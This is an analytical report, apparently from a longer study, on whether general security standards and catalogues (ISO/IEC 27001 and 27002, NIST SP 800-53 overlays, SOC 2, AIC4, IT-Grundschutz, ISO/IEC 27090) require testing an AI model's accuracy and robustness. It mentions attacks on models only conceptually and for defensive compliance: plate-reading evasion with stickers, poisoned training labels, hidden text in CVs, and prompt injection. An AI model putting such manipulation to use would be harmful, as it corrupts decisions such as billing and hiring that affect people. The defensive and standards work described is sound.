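Control 8.29, on security testing, seems the most likely place for a robustness test. It requires only that the organisation define and implement security testing processes in the development life cycle, according to Cloudaware's *8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance*, a software vendor's copy of the Annex A entry. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends a test plan that sets out the inputs, the expected outputs under a range of conditions, and the criteria for evaluating the results. It also recommends independent acceptance testing after the developers' own tests, to confirm that the system works as expected and only as expected.

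A robustness test would fit into that plan with no trouble. The operator could write, for example:

- The test uses 5,000 photos, with some from every camera.
- The testers blur each photo by a fixed amount.
- The model passes if it reads at least 97% of the plates correctly overall and at least 90% at every camera.

The operator chose every figure in this list, since the guidance gives no metric, set of disturbances, number of inputs or threshold. Control 8.29 is meant to check whether the system meets its information security requirements, and the guidance lists security functions such as user authentication, secure coding and secure configurations as things to test. An operator that tests the login page, the encryption and the server settings has therefore done security testing, even if it has never tested the model on a blurred photo.

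### Does the open-ended risk assessment cover robustness?

Some security consultants think a well-run ISMS is enough to secure AI. According to *ISO 27001 and AI*, a guide by the consultancy 27kay, organisations don't need a separate framework for AI security risks because Annex A already provides the relevant controls.

27kay's argument can be taken further, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation include any threat in its risk assessment and add any control to those in Annex A. Evasion, the use of adversarial examples, can make information wrong. An organisation can therefore enter evasion as a risk within its ISMS and choose robustness testing as the control. On this view, the standard already covers robustness, and an organisation that doesn't test for it has done its risk assessment badly.

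This is a decent argument, and each premise is at least partly true.

#### The risk assessment is open-ended

Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation may consider any cause of risk, including hackers, floods, tired employees and stickers on number plates, but the risks must be to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A misread number plate therefore counts only if the organisation regards it as a loss of integrity.

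The organisation decides what level of risk it accepts, so it could list evasion as a risk, judge the damage to be small and do nothing further.

#### Annex A is not exhaustive

ISO/IEC 27001 states in a note to its requirements that organisations can add controls to those it lists. Additional controls could come, for example, from the catalogues published by the US standards institute NIST or by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

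However, the mandatory check against Annex A can't show an organisation that it lacks a robustness test, because Annex A doesn't include one. The organisation doesn't have to explain the omission in its Statement of Applicability either, since it only has to justify excluding controls that Annex A lists.

#### Evasion can go into the risk register

It can, and Bezombes and colleagues support this by classing evasion as an attack on integrity. The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 27002 fits less well. The standard defines an attack as an unauthorised attempt to destroy, alter, disable or gain access to an asset, or to expose, steal or misuse one. A driver who puts a sticker on his own plate hasn't touched any of the operator's assets. He is arguably trying to falsify the billing record, which is an asset, and that is probably good enough for a risk register. To cover the blurred photo, the operator would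 have to treat vibration as a threat to its billing data, which the standard also allows because it defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident.

Recognising a risk doesn't guarantee a suitable control. Advisera's *How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001*, a guide by a compliance software company, lists data poisoning, adversarial attacks and "defective models" as threats. It recommends eleven controls, including a security policy, an inventory, access control, secure development and change management. Both the guide and 27kay's table omit controls 8.26 and 8.29, the most natural places for a robustness test. Advisera also describes an adversarial attack as submitting deceptive training data, which is poisoning. An organisation that copied this entry into its risk register could easily overlook evasion.

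#### Permission and obligation

The premises show that ISO/IEC 27001 allows an organisation to test robustness, but not that it requires this. For example, three motorway operators might have the same cameras and the same model.

The first operator lists altered plates as a risk and expects them to cost €200,000 a year, above the €50,000 it is willing to accept. It requires every new version of the model to read at least 95% of 2,000 altered plates correctly. The second operator lists the same risk, estimates the cost at €20,000 and accepts it, while the third never considers altered plates.

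All three operators could be certified. An alert auditor might question the third operator's work, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires a risk assessment process that produces valid results. But the standard has no list of AI threats that the auditor could compare with the operator's risk register.

ISO/IEC 27001 does help the first operator in one respect. Once an organisation decides a control is necessary, the standard requires it to carry out the treatment plan and document the results. The operator didn't have to include the robustness test, but having done so, it can't quietly drop the test when the budget gets tight. A customer can therefore check the Statement of Applicability for a robustness test.

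Legal requirements may also bring adversarial examples into the ISMS. The organisation has to determine the relevant requirements of interested parties, which can include legal ones, and control 5.31 covers legal requirements relevant to information security. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a provider could hardly leave out the article's cybersecurity paragraph, which mentions adversarial examples. Control 5.31 requires the organisation to identify and document such requirements and its approach to meeting them, but it doesn't prescribe a test. Requirements on accuracy and natural robustness might not count as relevant to information security at all.

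BSI is more cautious than 27kay. It advises certificate holders to check whether their existing controls are sufficient, because problems such as model evasion and bias may require additional controls from ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. 27kay also recommends ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations that develop models, build AI into their products or use it for high-risk decisions, so the two views overlap. Both companies sell services that match their advice.

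### Does "integrity" include a model's accuracy?

The final draft of the new ISO/IEC 27000, from March 2026, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Every certified organisation has to consider the integrity of its information, and a model's outputs are information. So, regardless of the debate about risk registers, it seems that every certified organisation has to consider whether its model's outputs are accurate.

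The definition matters somewhat because ISO/IEC 27001 takes its terms from whichever edition of ISO/IEC 27000 is the latest. That edition came out in July 2026 and, according to its foreword, is "no longer a terminology document". It keeps only the definitions it needs for its own overview.

"Accuracy" can mean that stored information matches what was recorded or that a prediction matches what happens. Information security concerns the first meaning, because it preserves the integrity of information that already exists. If a weather service forecasts 18 degrees and stores "18" in its archive, it has preserved the forecast accurately, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong and the temperature reaches only 12 degrees.

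The two kinds of accuracy also need different tests. An integrity check compares stored data with an earlier copy of itself, usually through a hash, while a test of predictions compares them with the world. Suppose the plate reader processes 10,000 cars and gets 9,800 right. A year later, the operator finds that all 10,000 database entries are exactly as the model wrote them. The data passes its integrity check, but the model's accuracy is still 98%, and hashing can't detect the 200 entries that were wrong when the model wrote them.

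The definition doesn't mention storage, so it could be read to cover records that were wrong from the start. If a clerk mistypes a customer's address, most people would call the record inaccurate even though nobody has altered it since, and a misread plate is inaccurate in the same way. Under this reading, the organisation still uses its risk assessment to choose how large an error to accept, how to test for it and what threshold to set.

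Elsewhere, ISO/IEC 27002 uses "accuracy" or "accurate" for inventories, clocks and log entries, so a keyword search can mislead. The most relevant use is in the guidance for control 8.30, on outsourced development, which recommends acceptance testing for the "quality and accuracy of the deliverables". A company that pays a developer to build a model could cite this to demand an accuracy test. But the guidance doesn't explain how to measure accuracy, and the control applies only when an outside developer does the work.

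#### Where integrity and accuracy meet

Stored data affects a model's predictions through training. Suppose the supplier has 50,000 labelled photos, and an intruder relabels 500 of them from 8 to B. This is a clear breach of integrity, because the stored labels no longer match the approved ones. If the supplier trains a new model on them, it will learn to confuse the two characters and become less accurate. The ordinary controls protect accuracy directly in this case. Access restrictions make the break-in harder, and checking the data against a hash of the approved dataset reveals the change before training begins.

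A hash only detects changes made after it was computed. If the supplier bought the photos from a data broker and the labels were already wrong, the hash will still match. Bezombes and colleagues point out that training data often comes from many sources and goes through several transformations, and that standards don't fully address how to trace it. They also consider poisoning easy when a model keeps learning during operation, because it is very hard to check the quality of incoming data in real time.

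People may also mislabel data by mistake. In one of the report's examples, someone has labelled a picture of a dog as a wolf. A model trained on enough such pictures will make the same errors whether the person mislabelled them maliciously or by mistake.

Control 8.33 of ISO/IEC 27002 also recommends storing test information securely, because tampering can lead to invalid results. If somebody removes the 300 most difficult photos from the operator's test set, the measured accuracy will rise although the model is no better. Information security can make an accuracy figure more trustworthy, but the operator still has to measure the accuracy.

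### Why a software flaw can be patched and a model's sensitivity can't

Control 8.8 deals with technical vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control that one or more threats can exploit. A model that misreads a license plate because of a small sticker has such a weakness, since a driver can exploit the error. One might conclude that vulnerability management covers adversarial examples.

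The process in the guidance is meant for a different kind of weakness. The organisation keeps an inventory with the vendor, name and version of each piece of software. It watches for reports of vulnerabilities, uses scanning tools suited to its technology, and commissions penetration tests. When it finds a flaw, it checks that an update works and has no unacceptable side effects, then installs it.

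This works well for a typical software flaw. Suppose the program that opens the camera's image files crashes when a file is smaller than its stated size. The mistake is in a particular piece of code, and every copy of that version has it. A programmer adds a check, the vendor publishes a new version, and a tester confirms that the malicious file no longer crashes the program.

A model's sensitivity to its inputs usually cannot be traced to a single wrong number and corrected, because the model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that it acquired in training. The sticker that makes the model read an 8 as a B is only one possible change to the photo, and nobody can list all the others that would have the same effect. Bezombes and colleagues also describe machine learning as a black box, which makes such weaknesses hard to find by inspection.

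The supplier can retrain the model on photos it got wrong, but this is less like a patch than it sounds, because retraining can also add errors on other plates. Suppose the cameras record 2,000 blurred plates ending in 8 and 100,000 clear plates ending in B. The old model misreads 6% of the blurred 8s, which makes 120 errors. After retraining it misreads only 1%, or 20. But it also misreads more of the clear Bs as 8s, and its error rate on them rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from 100 errors to 300. Total errors on these plates rise from 220 to 320, so the operator sends out 100 more wrong bills than before, even though the supplier has fixed the problem with blurred 8s.

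For a software flaw, the operator can check whether it has installed the patch, but for a model's sensitivity it has to ask how often the model fails, under which disturbances, and whether that is acceptable. A vulnerability scanner that looks for known flaws in known versions can't determine this, because the answer depends on the particular model and cameras.

Ordinary patches can also fail. ISO/IEC warns that an update may not solve the problem and may have negative side effects. The guidance also lists measures for flaws without a patch, and several suit models quite well. The operator can filter suspicious inputs, increase monitoring, or switch off the affected service. For example, it could stop automatic billing at the camera with the worst vibration until someone repairs the mount. These measures reduce the harm, and a robustness test would show whether they reduce it enough.

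### ENISA's case for using general standards

In a report for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues argue that general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 either apply to AI already or can apply to it with suitable guidance. Their main reason is that AI is, in essence, software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI. They consider both standards relevant to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and add ISO 9001 mainly for data quality.

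Data poisoning is one case where guidance would help. Good practices against data manipulation have existed for a long time, but a standard that describes them won't mention poisoning, so a security manager might not realise that existing measures help against it. A short explanation that poisoning is a form of data manipulation would solve part of the problem without adding any controls.

The report is equally clear about the limits of this approach. Besides the point that certification concerns the organisation and not the individual system, it raises several others:

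- The opacity of some models can get in the way of ordinary software quality assurance.
- Research on adversarial examples, and on how to measure robustness against them, was still developing in 2023. Results were often not comparable, so it wasn't always clear which defence worked under which conditions.
- Existing standards did not fully reflect the particular features of machine learning, especially in their metrics and test procedures.

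The claim that AI is software is true of most of an AI system. The plate reader's cameras, servers, databases and user accounts need the same protection as any others, and the controls carry over with little effort. The claim is weaker for the model itself, because programmers can't read a model as they read code to see what it is supposed to do. They have to test it to learn how it behaves, so the missing metrics and test procedures matter most for the model.

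Bezombes and colleagues conclude that the general standards can "partially mitigate" the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. This supports using ISO/IEC 27001 as a foundation and adding an analysis of the specific system, but it does not establish that a certificate covers robustness. They also recommend that standards bodies write technical guidance on applying existing security standards to AI. ISO/IEC 27090 was at an early stage of drafting at the time.

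## Other security catalogues and how they are mapped onto AI systems

ISO/IEC 27002 is one of several large catalogues of security controls. The US standards institute NIST publishes one that American government agencies have to use, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has its own. An organisation that already follows one of these will want to know which of the new requirements for AI systems its existing controls already meet. The usual way to find out is a control mapping, a table that links the requirements of one document to the controls of another and records how far they match.

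### How to make a control mapping

Suppose the company that sells the CV-ranking tool already follows NIST's catalogue because it has American customers, and wants to know how much of Article 15 of the AI Act those controls cover.

The company first chooses a source, the document whose requirements it has to meet (here Article 15), and a target, the document whose controls it already has. Swapping the two would change the result, because a long catalogue may cover everything in a short law even though the law covers very little of the catalogue. The company should also note the edition of each document, since a change to either can make the mapping outdated.

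It then lists the source's requirements one by one. "An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" has to become at least three rows, because otherwise good cybersecurity alone would be enough to mark the whole phrase as met.

Next, the company compares each requirement with every control that might match it. It asks what somebody would have to do to satisfy the control, and whether that would also satisfy the requirement. The answer is one of four relations: equal, subset, overlap or none. These invented examples show how each one works:

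| Relation | Requirement | Control | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Log every login to the tool | Record each login to the tool | Nothing |
| Subset: the requirement is part of the control | Back up the model every week | Back up all files every day | Nothing |
| Subset: the control is part of the requirement | Test each new version for security flaws and ranking errors | Test each new version for security flaws | Test for ranking errors |
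| Overlap | Scan uploaded CVs for viruses and hidden text | Scan all uploads and emails for viruses | Scan CVs for hidden text |
| None | State the tool's accuracy in the instructions | Lock the server room | State the accuracy |

The word "subset" is only useful if the mapping states which item is part of the other, because the company has finished in one of the two subset rows but hasn't tested the ranking at all in the other.

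Finally, the company describes each gap specifically, for example as "no check for hidden text" rather than "partly covered", so that the engineer who has to close it knows what to build.

Chaining mappings together is also a mistake. The requirement about hidden text overlaps with the control on scanning uploads and emails. That control might overlap with a third document's rule on email attachments, but that rule does not address hidden text in a CV. Joining two published mappings in a spreadsheet can easily produce a false match like this, so each pair of documents needs its own comparison.

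### What SP 800-53 contributes

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains security and privacy controls for information systems and organisations. Release 5.2.0, published in August 2025, concentrates on the security and reliability of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). Each control has a code, such as SA-11 for developer testing, and a number in brackets after the code marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. NIST also publishes baselines, which are selections of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

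Four of the controls look relevant to how well a model works.

SA-11 (developer testing) requires the developer to plan security and privacy assessments, run tests, keep evidence of the results and correct the flaws it finds. The organisation chooses how often, how deeply and how widely to test, according to the copy of the control on a personal web page, *SA-11 Developer Testing and Evaluation*. One option is regression testing, which checks that a new version still does what the old one did. The hiring company could use these choices to require every retrained model to rank the same 2,000 CVs at least as well as its predecessor. That would be a useful accuracy test, but neither SA-11 nor control 8.29 of ISO/IEC 27002 requires it.

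In penetration testing, CA-8, testers attack a system the way a criminal would. The company decides whether they upload CVs with hidden text to manipulate a ranking or only try to steal the database. Manipulating a ranking once proves only that the weakness exists. The company would also need to know how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded.

Input validation, SI-10, requires the system to check that inputs have a valid form. *Information Input Validation*, STIGViewer's copy of the control, includes NIST's example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so the system should reject "387", "abc" and "%K%". But the system accepts 80 from an applicant with 8 years of experience. It also accepts a CV with hidden text, just as the plate reader accepts a blurred photo.

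The enhancement SI-10(3) comes closer to covering robustness. According to Open Security Architecture, a website that publishes free security design patterns, it requires an organisation to verify that the system behaves predictably when it receives invalid inputs. The CV with hidden text is a valid input, so this check doesn't cover it. Open Security Architecture argues elsewhere that checking the format of an AI system's training data is not enough, and that the data must also be checked for representativeness, bias and quality. This is sensible advice, but an organisation that checks only formats still meets the wording of SI-10.

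Integrity checks (SI-7) detect unauthorised changes to software and data. Like the nightly fingerprint of the plate-reading model, they can't show whether an approved model is accurate.

### Adapting a catalogue with an overlay

A mapping compares two documents, while an overlay adapts one catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's announcement *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. For example, an overlay for computers on a hospital ward might require screens to lock after two minutes of inactivity and explain how staff can still log in quickly in an emergency.

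NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI. NIST (2026) described the method in an annotated outline for a workshop in January 2026, and the method itself begins with a mapping:

1. NIST takes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and maps the attacks and their countermeasures to controls in SP 800-53.
2. It identifies the controls that it can assume an organisation already has, because they belong to the moderate baseline.
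3. It tailors the controls to the use case. It can change a control's wording, recommend values for the blanks, or add to the discussion, which is the explanatory text below each control.

The overlays start from a taxonomy of attacks, which does not include ordinary disturbances such as an applicant scanning her CV sideways. They can therefore cover natural robustness only where a measure against attackers also happens to help with such disturbances.

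The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, and has two use cases. One is predicting when machines will need maintenance. The other is very similar to the hiring tool. A model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first screening, and the organisation updates the model after interviews and hires.

Four of the outline's examples concern accuracy or disturbed inputs:

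| Control | What NIST adds for predictive AI | What the organisation still has to decide or find out |
|---|---|---|
| CM-4 Impact analyses | Small configuration changes can affect the accuracy of outputs, so the analysis should include the model's behaviour | How to measure the effect on accuracy |
| SA-15(1) Quality metrics | Metrics can serve as benchmarks for resilience to known attacks, and a model that misses its metrics should not go live | Which metrics to use, and which values to require |
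| SC-5(3) Detection and monitoring | Protection against perturbations that affect performance relative to its thresholds | The thresholds, and which perturbations to expect |
| SI-4(2) Automated real-time analysis | Automated tools identify attempts at poisoning and evasion | How many attempts the tools miss |

The guidance on SA-15(1) is the most useful. If a model shouldn't go live until it meets the organisation's metrics, those metrics are acceptance criteria. The hiring company could require that hidden text moves no more than 1% of manipulated CVs into the top 50. But it could also choose a metric that is much easier to meet, because the outline only suggests what the metrics "can include".

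SC-5(3) is a strange place to put perturbations because it belongs to a control against denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. A machine-learning engineer who wants guidance on robustness is unlikely to look there.

CM-4 and SI-4(2) are in the moderate baseline. An organisation that has implemented this baseline therefore already carries out impact analyses and automated monitoring, and only has to extend them to the model. SA-15(1) and SC-5(3) are not in the baseline and would be new to many organisations.

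The outline gives eleven worked examples. In each, NIST adds to the discussion of the control but doesn't change the wording of the control itself. For vulnerability scanning, it also recommends when to scan, for instance after significant changes to the model. Discussion text explains a control without adding to what it requires, so on this evidence the overlay would give organisations better advice about their models but no new obligation to test them.

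NIST lists penetration testing, integrity checks and input validation only as further candidates, with no guidance for AI yet. It could still add a proper robustness test there, and it has invited suggestions for new controls.

#### Status of the overlays

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of the US fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish all five volumes in 2027. In early December 2026, the newest document on the project page was still the January outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

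An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST renamed its overlays project on 20 October and changed the abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. The overlays still cover ordinary AI systems, including chatbots and CV screening. NIST says they focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users.

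The overlays will be voluntary. NIST describes them as suggestions and says an organisation can use as many or as few as it likes, so a company that claims to follow them should be able to list the controls it adopted.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) also published a draft of a new edition of the attack taxonomy, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents. The January outline uses the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to redo part of the mapping before it has finished the overlays.

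### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other project for AI security is more general. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that an organisation can achieve with whatever controls it prefers. One outcome is that the organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) gives advice for AI and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome. It does this separately for securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI.

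The draft treats adversarial inputs as a new class of vulnerability that organisations should identify, track and record. It gives this work the top priority for securing AI systems. It also suggests monitoring a system's inputs for signs of such attacks.

Some of the advice applies to accidental failures too. Megas and colleagues warn that an AI system may produce unexpected outputs when an input falls outside its training data. They consider it difficult, or even impossible, to predict how a change will affect a model without making it and testing the result. They also point out that restoring an older version may not help, because it may have the same weakness, as a backup of the hiring tool would if the tool had always favoured CVs with hidden text.

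The draft cautions that a model's accuracy figure often doesn't fully reflect whether it performs well enough. It recommends choosing metrics that suit the organisation's goals, for instance by deciding whether false alarms or missed cases matter more. This is good advice about measurement, but the draft sets no minimum accuracy and covers only cybersecurity.

The clearest instruction to test is in the advice on AI that defends networks, where Megas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and evaluation gates that block deployment if safety or quality drops. The matching entry for securing AI systems in general only mentions things to consider, such as repeatability and bias towards certain inputs. There seems to be no good reason for this difference, since an evaluation gate could work as well for a hiring tool as for a malware detector.

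The draft also shows how easily people can chain mappings. Next to the outcome on vulnerabilities, it lists SP 800-53 controls that could help, including penetration testing. That control is listed because it helps to find vulnerabilities in general, and a company's testers may never have touched the model. A yearly penetration test therefore doesn't show that the company has dealt with adversarial inputs, though someone reading across the row could conclude that it does.

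This project is unfinished too. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### SOC 2 and the German AIC4 catalogue

Two schemes for service providers come closer to covering accuracy. In both, an outside auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report for the provider's customers.

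SOC 2 audits are common among American software companies. An accountant carries out the audit using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity means that the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so that the provider meets its objectives.

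For ordinary software, this is nearly the missing accuracy test. A payroll service has to pay employees the right amounts, which can be calculated from their contracts. But no formula gives the right ranking of candidates for a hiring tool, so the meaning of "accurate" depends on what the provider has promised.

If the hiring company promises to rank every CV within five minutes, accurate processing means that no CV is lost and each score is matched to the right name, but the tool can still rank people badly. If the company promises that at least eight out of ten suitable applicants will appear in the top 50, it needs controls that show whether this happens. A customer should therefore check that the report includes processing integrity, and then read the provider's commitments.

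Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a separate criteria catalogue for AI cloud services, in 2021. It supplements C5, the office's cloud security catalogue, which covers matters such as access, encryption and data centres. AIC4 adds criteria on performance, robustness, data quality, explainability and bias.

| | SOC 2 with processing integrity | AIC4 beside C5 |
|---|---|---|
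| Systems covered | Any service | AI services in the cloud |
| Where accuracy comes in | The provider's own objectives for processing | Separate criteria on the model's performance |
| Where robustness comes in | Only if the provider's objectives or risks include it | Separate criteria on testing the model |
| Who sets the pass mark | The provider | The provider |

An auditor applying AIC4 should report it as a failing if a provider has never tested its model's robustness. The same omission may not be a failing under SOC 2 if the provider never promised robustness and didn't identify it as a risk.

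The design of AIC4 also suggests that the Federal Office did not think a cloud security catalogue was enough for AI, since it could have published a short guide to applying C5 instead. Still, an AIC4 report covers whether the provider has suitable controls and, in the fuller type of report, whether they worked over a period. A provider that sets a modest performance threshold can pass, so the customer needs to compare the test results with its own requirements.

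### How much of an AI standard does SP 800-53 cover?

Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* maps 37 clauses of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to controls in SP 800-53. For each clause, it lists the controls that help, gives a numerical estimate of how much of the clause they cover, and describes the gap.

The average score is 53.0%, and no clause reaches the 85% needed for full coverage. Eleven clauses have substantial coverage, with scores of at least 65%. Of the other 26 (70% of the total), 18 have partial coverage and 8 have weak coverage, with scores below 40%.

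The descriptions of the gaps are more informative than the average. Open Security Architecture finds only minor gaps for change management and logging, where ordinary security practice applies well. For testing and validation, it lists six matching controls, including developer testing, vulnerability scanning and integrity checks, but the gap includes validating the model's accuracy and testing its robustness and resistance to attacks. For monitoring, the gap includes gradual loss of accuracy. The controls of ISO/IEC 27002 have much the same strengths and weaknesses, so the problem isn't limited to one catalogue.

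Open Security Architecture calls its figures informed estimates and advises readers to have qualified assessors check them. It gives no measure of how closely two experts would agree. It cites some controls that NIST has withdrawn, such as AC-13 and RA-4, and some of its clause titles differ from those in ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it labels clause A.6.2.5 as change management, but the standard's heading is "AI system deployment". These problems don't undermine the finding that SP 800-53 lacks tests for models, which anyone can confirm from the controls, but the 53.0% figure isn't reliable to a decimal place.

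#### How an average can hide a missing test

Suppose a buyer has five requirements for a hiring tool and scores two imaginary catalogues against them.

| Requirement | Catalogue A | Catalogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the model | 95% | 60% |
| Log every ranking | 90% | 60% |
| Approve every change | 90% | 60% |
| Back up the model | 85% | 60% |
| Test the model on manipulated CVs | 0% | 60% |
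| **Average** | **72%** | **60%** |

Catalogue A has the higher average coverage at 72%, which Open Security Architecture's scale would class as substantial. But a company could meet every requirement in Catalogue A without testing whether hidden text changes its rankings. Catalogue B's coverage is mediocre throughout, but it requires part of that test.

The average also depends on how finely the buyer divides the requirements. If the buyer splits logging into three rows, for rankings, logins and changes to settings, and Catalogue A scores 90% on each, its average rises from 72% to 77% even though it has no new controls.

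Partial scores can also hide a gap within a single row. A catalogue that requires security tests but no tests of the model itself may still earn half marks on a testing clause. A buyer who sees only an average should ask for the lowest score and the list of requirements that no control meets.

### Extending IT-Grundschutz with AI modules

Other researchers have used a mapping to work out what to add to the IT-Grundschutz catalogue, the German Federal Office for Information Security's framework for building an ISMS. IT-Grundschutz is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001 and consists of modules for particular parts of an organisation's IT, such as backups or cloud services. An organisation picks the modules that match what it has and carries out their requirements.

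Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, compares the 2023 edition of IT-Grundschutz with a framework of good practice for AI security from ENISA. The comparison has four steps:

1. Identify common uses of classical and generative AI.
2. Describe what each use consists of, including hardware, models, data and processes.
3. Match these parts with existing modules, and note the parts that no module fits.
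4. Analyse the risks to the leftover parts, and write requirements for new modules.

This approach starts with the things an organisation has to protect, rather than mapping one list of requirements to another. That makes it harder to overlook a part such as the training data, which a catalogue written for ordinary IT may not cover.

Pötsch finds that several existing modules suit AI systems as they are, including those on data protection, backups, cloud use and outsourcing. For the rest, he proposes four new ones:

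- The governance module covers rules, legal compliance and monitoring for AI services.
- The data module covers training data and the records about it, such as its source and quality.
- The model module covers risks to the model, including manipulation.
- The platform module covers the secure setup and operation of AI services.

Pötsch concludes that organisations could model a broad range of AI systems in IT-Grundschutz with these additions. He considers extending an ISMS in this way an effective strategy for complying with Article 15 of the AI Act.

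This is plausible for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It is less convincing for accuracy and natural robustness, because Pötsch explains that the new modules emphasise security. He leaves other aspects of trustworthy AI, such as transparency, to a separate AI management system. The paper describes each module in a paragraph and includes neither a list of individual requirements nor a trial in a real organisation. It therefore supports the view that existing security frameworks need extra parts for AI, but it can't show how well these four modules would work.

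He also sees the modules as a complement to C5 and AIC4, which are aimed at cloud service providers, while the modules are written from the user's standpoint. A German employer that rents a hiring tool could apply the modules to its own use of the tool and ask the provider for an AIC4 report.

### A line-by-line audit of AI governance frameworks

Of the three studies, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) has the most elaborate method, but it is also the least concerned with security certificates. It examines three AI governance frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the ICO (the British data protection regulator), and ALTAI (an EU checklist for trustworthy AI).

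Five researchers each read the documents line by line and noted security concerns. A concern was any recommendation or policy that could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written. They discussed their disagreements and dropped the concerns they could not agree on. Four industry experts then checked the findings. The final list contains 136 concerns.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.88 for the NIST framework, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above the usual threshold of 0.8 for good reliability. This agreement makes the list more trustworthy than one person's opinion, though people with similar training can make the same mistake.

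The researchers then rated each concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). The risk score combines the two:

risk score = probability × severity

A likely problem (4) with critical consequences (3) scores 12 out of a possible 20. This simple formula can give very different problems the same score. A catastrophe that will probably never happen scores 1 × 4 = 4, and a likely but trivial fault scores 4 × 1 = 4, although most organisations would want to handle them differently.

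*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* uses the risk scores to compare causes and frameworks. Each cause's share is the sum of its risk scores divided by the total for all concerns. In ALTAI, processes without enough detail had an average share of 0.33. The paper also reports that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that 80.00% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. These percentages refer to concerns found in the texts, so they don't measure how likely an organisation is to suffer an attack.

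The study examined whether AI governance frameworks provide enough security, which is almost the reverse of asking whether a security standard ensures an accurate model. It did not audit ISO/IEC 27001, IT-Grundschutz or any other ISMS standard. The paper acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI had other purposes, and mainly criticises organisations' use of them as security guides. Its definition of a concern focuses on unauthorised access and exposed data, so a framework's failure to mention measuring a model's accuracy would not by itself have counted as one of the 136 concerns.

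## Security standards written for AI systems

Standards bodies are filling some of the gaps in the general security catalogues with separate standards for AI. ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 27090. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three official standards organisations, are drafting prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers cybersecurity. ETSI, the third, has published EN 304 223. All three documents deal with attacks on models, which Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 does not mention.

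### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 was published on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISS, 2026). The standard's stated aim is "to provide information to organizations" about the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them. It is therefore guidance and contains no requirements, so auditors can't certify an organisation against it.

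The title of ISO/IEC 27090 no longer makes it obvious that the standard is guidance. ANSI's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a catalogue entry for an earlier draft, has "Guidance for addressing security threats" in the title, but the published version drops the word "guidance". A buyer who reads that a supplier "complies with ISO/IEC 27090" could easily assume that the supplier has passed a test.

The standard's three main clauses cover how information security applies to AI (clause 5), how an attacker can compromise a system (clause 6), and the mitigations (clause 7). Clause 7 also covers how a mitigation interacts with different threats and with other mitigations. For example, limiting how many photos an outsider can send to a plate reader makes it harder to copy the model and to search for a sticker that fools it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they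 affect.

ISO27001security counts at least a dozen attacks, with about a page of advice on each. Besides poisoning and evasion, they include:

- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data
- model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to work out sensitive information about its training data
- model stealing, which copies the model itself
- prompt injection, which slips instructions into the text that a model reads
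- output injection, which uses a model's output to attack the next program in the chain.

A page is enough to explain evasion to a security manager and suggest some countermeasures, but probably not to design a test for a particular plate reader.

#### The missing accidents

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 27090 is that it concentrates on deliberate attacks. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post about the final draft, points out that the first sentence of clause 5 is about attacks. The post argues that the standard gives too little attention to insiders, to accidental and natural threats such as design flaws, bugs and power problems, and to consequences for anyone other than the organisation that owns the AI.

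One opening sentence is weak evidence, but a change in the scope's wording also supports the criticism. The 2025 draft was about "security threats and failures", while the published standard is about "security threats and compromises". Someone normally causes a compromise, whereas a system can fail on its own.

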